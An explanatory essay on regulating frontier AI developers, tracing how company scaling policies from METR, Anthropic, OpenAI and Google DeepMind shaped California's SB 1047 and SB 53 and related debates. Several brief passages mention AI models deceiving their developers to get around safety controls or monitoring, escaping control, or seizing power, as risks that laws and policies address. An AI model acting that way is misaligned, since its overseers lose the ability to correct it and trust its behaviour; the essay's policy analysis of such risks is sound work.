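# Targeted and broad regulation of frontier AI developers, and company scaling policies as models for law

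## Scaling policies, and what "targeted" and "broad" mean

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that deals with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these companies wrote rules for themselves before any American or European legislature did. From September 2023 they published documents naming the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a test finds one. Legislatures then took up the idea. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow such a document. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's client alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models obliges signatories to keep a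 similar document, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In early December 2026, policymakers and industry were still arguing over whether it should write a single national framework or leave room for the states, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

People who work on these laws disagree about whether documents that companies wrote for themselves make good templates for statutes. They also disagree about whether the law should cover only a few large developers and the worst disasters, or many more organisations and everyday harms as well.

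### How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy is a voluntary, published document in which a developer commits to safeguards for dangerous capabilities in its models. "Scaling" means making models more capable by any route, including better training methods and tools. Most scaling policies consist mainly of rules of the form "if a model has this dangerous capability, then we will apply these safeguards."

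A company wants to release a new model. Testers measure how much more the model would help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon than textbooks and a search engine would. If it would help only slightly more, the company can release it with ordinary precautions. Otherwise, the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and the company must have those safeguards working before release. It must be able to stop a terrorist group from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It must also limit use of the model, through measures such as monitoring and trained refusals, in ways that hold up against people trying to get around them.

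The company needs both because usage limits restrain only its own users, and a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without monitoring. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the 2023 proposal that gave these documents their name, uses the same example and sets a different consequence for each failure. Under the proposal, a developer that cannot enforce the usage limits should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A rule of this kind can stop training as well as release.

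Much depends on how much help a model must give to meet a company's threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' wording as of December 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set its threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI looked for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether a model gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift, meaning help beyond what they would otherwise have had, to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. The three thresholds are similar, and each depends on a term that the company itself has to interpret.

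OpenAI also set two threshold levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Outsiders learn about the test results mainly from a system card, a report on a model's tests, capabilities, limits and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. In its first scaling policy, Anthropic promised one, under the older name "model card", for each significant new model.

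### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, defined the responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Under its definition, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. In a good RSP, according to METR, the developer states which observations would show that continuing is unsafe, which protections it needs, how it will test for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

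METR meant the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found a danger. That argument depends on reliable tests, and METR conceded that the science of such evaluations was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms. METR also allowed that a developer might continue past its own limits if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

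METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. It edited this passage in October 2023 after some readers feared that people would take it to mean the opposite. METR hoped that later regulators could draw on companies' experience of running the tests, but added that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

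Anthropic (2023) put its RSP into force on 19 September, a week before the date on METR's proposal, and credited METR's staff and the researcher Paul Christiano with the framework behind it. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning it might produce weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay release whenever it could build a model but not meet the safety requirements for that model's level. It also promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. The policy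 has changed a good deal since, and Zhu counts nine versions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published equivalents called the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. Governments then helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They were to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides no penalty for breaking them.

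Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR found that twelve had published a policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia contain capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed six signatories with nothing published, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

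A safety framework is a document of this kind that a law or an official code requires a developer to write, publish or follow. Its contents may be almost the same as those of a scaling policy, but a developer that drops a promise from a scaling policy faces criticism, while one that breaks a safety framework under SB 53 can face a civil penalty.

### Three choices behind "targeted" and "broad"

Targeted regulation usually means rules that bind only frontier developers and address mainly catastrophic risks. Broad regulation covers many developers and deployers, many kinds of harm, or both. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system somebody else built, such as an employer using a hiring tool it bought.

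People use "targeted" and "broad" about different things. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the "targeted approach" of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, meaning that it covers only a handful of companies. In Anthropic's October 2024 essay *The case for targeted regulation*, the word has more to do with concentrating on catastrophic risks and keeping unrelated burdens out of the law. The essay also argues against regulating general-purpose models use by use, which is a separate issue. Lawmakers therefore have three choices to make: whom to bind, which harms to cover, and whether to attach the rule to building a model or to using it.

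**Whom the law binds.** Laws aimed at frontier developers usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

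Lawmakers can also regulate parties other than the developer. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. These thresholds are well below the thousands of deaths or hundreds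 of billions of dollars mentioned in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but far above the harm from a biased hiring decision or a wrongly refused loan. EU rules for the most capable models also cover societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Lawmakers also have to define when a danger has become a "critical safety incident," an event that should be reported to the government. Their definitions vary. SB 53 counts theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives counts the theft even if no one is harmed.

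A rule about building applies to a model because of what it is, and requires the developer to test it, guard its weights and publish the findings, whatever customers later do with it. A rule about use applies when somebody uses a system for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It can cover a simple scoring program far below any compute threshold, because the size of the model does not matter. A frontier model inside a hiring tool can fall under both kinds of rule. The word "deploy" can cause confusion, because in SB 53 it means making a model available to others, which developers do. The law puts no duties on deployers in the sense of organisations that use other people's systems.

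The EU's AI Act has two rows in the table below because it contains one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems with sensitive uses.

| Law | Who is bound | Which harms | Building or using |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Model developers; heaviest duties from 10^25 FLOP or by official designation | Catastrophic and societal risks | Building and releasing |
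| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers and deployers of systems in listed areas, such as hiring | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Using, with duties on the system's developer too |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risks | Building and releasing, plus the developer's internal use |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Developers and deployers, with no compute threshold | Discrimination | Using AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending |

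Colorado's law was broad in whom it covered, including employers, lenders and landlords as well as software companies, but narrow in the harms it addressed, mainly discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models place the heaviest duties on a few developers but cover harms ranging from weapons to manipulation. SB 53 is narrow in both the developers and the harms it covers. Someone who asks for broader regulation may therefore want to cover more organisations, cover more harms, or add rules on use to rules on models, and can consistently want one of these without the others.

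Any law, whether targeted or broad, needs someone to check compliance. An independent verifier is an outside organisation that checks whether a developer has followed the rules or assessed its risks properly. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license these verifiers, which it calls independent verification organizations.

In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Under "floor" preemption, federal law displaces only weaker state laws, and stricter ones survive. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the Act's two sponsors, proposed changing that clause to floor preemption.

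There are four positions on these choices. Anthropic and others want to write company policies into law. They regard these policies as a "prototype" for regulation that lawmakers can make enforceable while leaving much of the detail to developers. Supporters of binding standards want public authorities to set requirements that go beyond what companies have chosen for themselves, and to have the power to block a dangerous release. Advocates of broad rules, including the privacy group EPIC, want the law to also protect people from everyday harms from AI use, and want states to remain free to go further than Congress. The White House and the technology trade group CCIA (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026) put American competitiveness first and favour a single, light national standard over differing state laws.

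## The case for writing company policies into law

In November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) also said that he did not want Anthropic's own policy "literally written into laws". He called it a first attempt that was almost certainly imperfect, and expected Anthropic to learn a great deal by carrying it out. He hoped that companies would improve on one another's versions and that governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of each.

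Amodei argued for starting with companies because dangers appear unevenly. More computing power improves models overall at a fairly predictable rate, but nobody can predict when a model will gain a particular skill, such as designing a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster. Legislators writing detailed rules under these conditions would have to guess. A company can write an if-then rule, apply it to real models, learn which tests don't work and revise the rule within months. Lawmakers can then use what worked.

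### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

Anthropic made this argument at length in October 2024, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic had been positive about the bill overall, but thought it had failed to win over enough of the people it affected. The company said it was open to different designs and wanted a proposal that enough of them could support. Rules modelled on several developers' existing practices were a natural candidate.

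Anthropic wanted governments to act within eighteen months. It pointed to a test of graduate-level science questions on which the best model's score had risen from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024, close to human experts' 81.2%. On a test of real software problems, models had gone from solving about 2% to 49% in a year. Anthropic conceded that a frontier model still gave a would-be weapon-maker only slightly more help than existing software and internet tools, but said the gap was growing fast. When the eighteen months ended in April 2026, California's SB 53 was in force but there was no federal law.

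Anthropic's main evidence that such rules could work was its own first year under a scaling policy. Companies usually build up security and testing after something goes wrong, but Anthropic had publicly committed to doing so beforehand, and its security, misuse and testing teams had to hire quickly to keep up. Staff also had to turn vague worries about misuse into specific accounts of who might do what with a model, because launch decisions now depended on those accounts. Anthropic concluded that a developer could comply with such a policy and stay competitive. This evidence is one company's account of itself, and it is fairly early because none of Anthropic's models had yet triggered the stricter safeguards.

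Anthropic still wanted a law, arguing that the public would demand reassurance that companies were keeping their promises. It asked for three things.

The first was transparency. In 2024 neither lawmakers nor the public could check whether a company was following its scaling policy, or what its tests had found. Anthropic proposed that the law require companies to publish these policies, describing their capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to each, and to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also wanted a way to verify that the published statements were accurate, but did not say who should do this.

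Anthropic itself pointed out that if companies only had to publish their policies, one could declare very weak practices and follow them faithfully. It therefore made a second request, for incentives to write better policies, and suggested several ways to provide them. Regulators could name the dangers that every policy must address, hold companies to a standard of reasonableness and leave the details to them. They could specify the standards that a policy must meet. Or they could question companies about their policies, compare the answers, and hold to account any developer whose policy fell obviously below the best practice of the others. Anthropic also mentioned indirect incentives without describing any. It was unsure which mechanism was best, but felt strongly that lawmakers should choose one that could change as practice improved.

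Anthropic left open which of these options it prefers, although this choice matters most to how strict the law would be. If regulators specify the standards, companies lose the final say over what counts as safe enough, which is close to what supporters of binding standards want. Companies would still set the standard among themselves if regulators only compared their policies, and any weakness shared by all the policies would go uncorrected.

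Anthropic's third request was for simple, focused rules that people can easily understand and that impose no burden unrelated to catastrophic risk. Part of the reasoning was political. Anthropic thought few things could harm the cause more than the public coming to associate preventing catastrophes with illogical paperwork. Tests that quickly clear harmless models would keep the burden small by sparing those models further delay. The company admitted that some burden would remain, but expected benefits to offset part of it, because better security also protects a developer's trade secrets and Anthropic's own safety research had repeatedly helped its other work.

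Anthropic applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It thought the law should treat these models according to their measured risk, including the risk that someone retrains a downloaded model on dangerous data, rather than favour or penalise them as a class.

### Regulating the model or its uses

Many lawmakers would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. Anthropic rejected this for general-purpose models, for two separate reasons.

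One argument for writing company policies into law is that AI products are hard to classify by use. Claude or ChatGPT can summarise a contract, write code or, in principle, help with a weapon. Regulating by use would require listing the uses in advance, and the same product would fall under nearly all of them. Anthropic thought it made more sense to regulate properties of the underlying model, such as its built-in safeguards.

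The other reason is that regulators can find frontier developers far more easily than the many thousands of businesses that build on their models. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, which few organisations can obtain.

Anthropic conceded that the first argument is weaker for business products, writing that distinguishing by use "may make more sense" when a company builds a frontier model into its own tool. But it added that many such tools, perhaps most, let the end user interact with the model, so someone could still use it for any task.

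Rules for developers can address catastrophic misuse, but some harms depend on how a customer uses the model. Suppose an employer buys a recruitment assistant built on a frontier model. If an applicant can get it to give instructions for making a pathogen, the model's developer has to fix that, and a rule about recruitment would not help. But if the assistant marks down applicants over fifty, the developer may not know. That harm depends on the employer's data, its question to the model and the weight it gave the answer. A safeguard against weapons does not protect those applicants, and the assistant's other possible uses do not make a hiring rule unworkable.

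The argument shows that rules on use cannot replace rules on models when the danger comes from a general ability, but not that rules on use are unnecessary. Anthropic did not claim that they were. When asked why it had left out deepfakes and child safety, it said it was addressing only risks that existing law covered poorly and that arise in models trained with a lot of computing power.

The practical argument could also weaken with time, because it depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June Advanced AI Framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. Regulators would then have to test a model, or rely on its developer's tests, to know whether the law applied to it.

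### From voluntary policy to law

Paul Christiano, who helped develop scaling policies, explained in October 2023 how he expected them to lead to regulation. Like METR, he did not think they could replace regulation, because some developers would never adopt them and nobody would adequately oversee those that did. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

Christiano claimed that company policies make such regulation easier to write and to pass. They give officials working examples and make it respectable to say that a developer may need serious precautions, or may need to stop. A published policy also gives critics something more definite to attack than a vague promise to be careful. Christiano added that he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed they would make regulation harder.

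He also estimated that a very good scaling policy, effectively implemented, might reduce the risk from AI about tenfold. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capability would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He did not consider the remaining risk acceptable. He wrote that it was reasonable to object to the word "responsible" for private companies that impose a 1% risk of extinction, and that a more pessimistic person might put the risk above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy.

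One reader called the tenfold figure wild, arguing that the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to make very capable AI systems do what their developers intend, which nobody knows. The reader added that even if the tests worked almost perfectly, they would lead to a pause of a few years, which might not be enough. Christiano replied that he had been imagining international coordination to regulate AI, with much more political will than existed at the time. He also thought an industry halted over safety could put perhaps a thousand times more effort into the problem than it would by default. The reader then raised their estimate of the effect of strong regulation only slightly, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25.

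Neither figure comes from data, and the condition that Christiano attached to his matters more than the number. His tenfold reduction assumes that states enforce good policies on everyone, so it is not an estimate of the benefit of the policies that companies had actually published. It also leaves out some dangers. Another reader pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere given a 15% chance that humanity would go wrong in other ways during rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano agreed that a scaling policy would not address those dangers.

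Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft its policy, described how such policies could become law in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). In his account, developers first adopt scaling policies that rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, because researchers can run these tests reliably. Governments see the system working and make it compulsory. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of seizing power would not try to, so the policies openly leave that requirement unspecified. Researchers later specify it by learning to inspect what goes on inside a model. Governments then make the inspection a condition of further scaling, so scaling stops if the research fails.

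Hubinger gave two political reasons for approaching companies before governments. First, the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and people give up future gains more readily than present ones. Second, governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the firms have accepted a safety standard and the others proceed without it, since the obvious remedy is to require every firm to meet the standard.

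At the start of 2025, a reader looking back at the post thought the plan had aged badly. The reader noted that Anthropic had still not written requirements for its level 4, saw no likely path to 80% of companies having reasonable policies in time, and thought the political climate made durable regulation doubtful. Later events partly support this view. By METR's count, only 60% of the Seoul signatories had a policy by December 2025, and the policies varied in strength. California still passed a law, but it left much of a framework's content to developers. The later steps in Hubinger's account, where the state decides what a developer must prove before scaling further, have therefore not happened there.

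Holden Karnofsky's case for writing company policies into law starts from disagreement among the public. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, including production of the most useful chips. But he saw little prospect of a coalition for a pause, because some people find the risks far-fetched, some think engineers will solve them in time, and some care more about keeping the United States ahead.

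Karnofsky shared METR's hope that people with all these views could accept a conditional pause. Once a broad group agrees that some conditions would justify stopping, it can argue about adding others, and he expected wider agreement to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to achieve. He also thought the best possible regulation would be very hard to design. For hard design problems, he prefers that someone make a first attempt, learn from its flaws and try again, which companies could start doing immediately.

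Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that governments might treat company policies as sufficient and pass no law, or might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation" when they could have done more. If there is strong political support for going further than companies want, he argued, lawmakers will treat industry practice as a minimum and build on it, and if there is little support, industry standards that include conditional pauses are better than nothing. Either way, he thought, regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

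This leaves out a third case, raised by several critics in 2023, in which the policies reassure people and so reduce support for stronger rules. One wrote that a scaling policy is no improvement if people mistake it for enough progress. Another called it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry writes the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion has some basis, since a law modelled on Anthropic's practice would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing, and most of the early advocates had ties to the company. Those ties are a reason to want evidence from independent sources, but they do not make the argument wrong.

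By February 2026, Karnofsky had mixed views on the results. He thought it was much easier to get a law requiring something developers already do than one requiring something none of them does yet, which supports the prototype argument. Much of the most promising legislation amounted to requiring developers to have a policy resembling an RSP. But he did not think any of it had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under defined conditions.

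### The 2025 transparency proposal

Anthropic's next proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), was more specific and in some respects more modest. The company asked for transparency rules as an interim step while others worked out safety standards and testing methods. It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months.

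The rules would bind only the largest developers. Anthropic gave example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. These developers would have to write and publish a safety framework, which Anthropic called a Secure Development Framework and described as similar to its own scaling policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

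Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* lists the minimum contents of a developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer would have to explain how it assesses and reduces those risks, how it may change the framework, and which corporate officer is responsible for it. It would also have to describe how employees can raise concerns, and confirm before releasing a frontier model that it had implemented the framework. It would have to publish a system card with each new model. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but would have to note each omission and give a reason.

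The text would make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it is following its framework. Anthropic chose this offence partly to extend whistleblower protections to employees. The law often protects workers who report a crime or a regulatory violation, but breaking a voluntary policy is neither. If lying about compliance were illegal, existing protections would cover workers who exposed it. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after the developer had been given thirty days to correct them.

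Anthropic claimed two advantages for putting these practices into law. A legal requirement would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone", because it would fix the duty to have a framework but leave most of its contents free to change. It would also stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily. Anthropic made the second point more strongly when it welcomed SB 53 in December 2025, saying the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified.

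This argument is strong because developers compete. A developer that keeps a burdensome promise while its rivals drop theirs is at a disadvantage, and the temptation to break it grows as the models become more valuable, which is also when the promise matters most. A law that binds all the large developers removes part of that temptation.

But the two advantages limit each other. If a developer remains free to change its framework, it can replace a strict threshold with a loose one and still comply, as long as it publishes and follows the new version. It can no longer do so quietly, but whether that restrains it depends on whether customers, journalists or legislators notice and impose consequences.

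The 2025 proposal also dropped much of what Anthropic had asked for nine months earlier. In 2024 Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies declare weak practices, and had suggested ways for regulators to demand better ones. The new proposal relied mainly on public comparison of companies' practices, which Anthropic hoped would show lawmakers whether they needed to do more. It replaced the earlier request for some way to verify companies' statements with a requirement that companies certify their own compliance. Its definition of catastrophic risk left out cyberattacks, which were prominent in the 2024 essay. The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that cause significant harm by acting against their developers' and users' intentions.

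### What has to be true for the position to hold

A law based on company policies inherits their faults. Anthropic's experience suggests that such policies are feasible. The company reported in February 2026 that it had put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that its policy had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. The thresholds were harder to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. If a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a regulator who writes that threshold into law will have the same difficulty.

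The policies also have to be stable enough to serve as a model. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced some of its firm commitments with nonbinding public goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as more honest than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. Supporters of legislation can fairly cite such changes as the reason to have a law, but a law that requires only publication would have allowed the same change. Anthropic also wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

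Finally, the case assumes that the largest developers are the right target. This is plausible if dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models and if the worst harms come from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The assumption is wrong if smaller developers can reproduce those capabilities before anyone has learned to defend against them, or if the harms that most need a remedy arise in ordinary use. Anthropic has changed its own proposed threshold. By June 2026 it wanted to cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue figure was five times the one it had suggested a year earlier, and the proposal was part of a framework in which the company asked for more than transparency.

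## What frontier laws took from company policies

California's legislators knew that they were turning company practice into law. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature put almost the same sentence into its own law a few months later. Neither state copied the companies' policies in full, and several duties in both laws came from elsewhere. California's legislators had first tried a bill that went well beyond what the companies had promised.

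### SB 1047: shutdowns and compute providers

Much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) resembled a company scaling policy. It would have required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" before training a large model, describing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. The protocol's requirements would have had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. The bill would also have required the developer to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full text on request, review the protocol every year and make senior staff responsible for compliance.

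Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

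Companies had already promised to hold back models that they could not make safe, but each company judged for itself whether it had kept the promise. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. One company's careful policy could therefore have raised the legal standard for its rivals. These considerations would not have been conclusive, so a court could also have found that the whole industry had failed to take reasonable care.

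SB 1047's shutdown requirement went further than the companies' promises. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training, the model itself and every copy or modified version under its control. The developer would also have had to describe in its protocol when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Unlike a pause in training or a delayed release, a full shutdown would have affected people already using the model. CSIS counts this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions.

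SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. These duties could hardly have come from a scaling policy, because a developer's scaling policy covers only its own conduct. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the company would have had to record the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to log the customer's IP addresses and times of access, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using. The state could then have learned of a large training run even if the developer had not disclosed it.

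None of the bills after SB 1047 that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has a shutdown requirement or puts duties on compute providers. European legislators never seriously considered either measure. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

### The veto and the California report

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Governor Newsom's veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The quoted message does not mention shutdowns or compute providers. Newsom wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems were developing,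 but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He accepted the part of the bill closest to company practice, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

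The report's case for transparency begins with the point that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they pose, and that officials cannot make good policy without that information. The group compared this with the tobacco industry, where companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. Requiring developers to publish risk assessments would make such concealment harder. The group wanted developers to disclose the risks they had found, the precautions they had taken against each, and their reasons for deciding that a model was safe. Businesses that build on the model could then adjust their own precautions.

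The tobacco comparison is strongest when a developer has clear findings that it would rather not publish. It is weaker when the developer does not know the answer, as when Anthropic's biology tests could neither rule out a serious risk nor prove one. Publishing inconclusive results still lets other researchers see how little the developer knows, and they may be able to suggest a better test.

The group also advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Companies, including OpenAI, often use the same comparison in their capability thresholds. SB 53 similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

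Some of the report's other recommendations had less to do with scaling policies. The group proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government and letting users do so voluntarily. It favoured outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. It also warned that a capable system might deceive its developer and get around safety controls, so oversight should cover what happens inside the company as well as what it releases.

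The report gave legislators grounds to require disclosure before anyone had settled how dangerous frontier models are. SB 53 adopts key elements of the report, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the developer secures unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and makes sure that staff follow these processes. Finally, it must cover how the developer takes account of national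 and international standards, when it will update the framework, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

Scaling policies also cover most of these subjects. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to each of them, without requiring any particular approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law specifies no tests, but a developer must follow whatever testing procedure it has published. The developer must also review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

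Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and list other steps taken under its framework. It can include all this in a system card, so a company that already published thorough system cards had little new to write. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports.

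Other duties are based less on company practice. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The committee thought this important because the most serious risks might appear well before a model's release. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

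Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047's wider definition would have covered the theft or escape of a model's weights if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 lets developers leave many near misses unreported, although a regulator could learn from them before a disaster.

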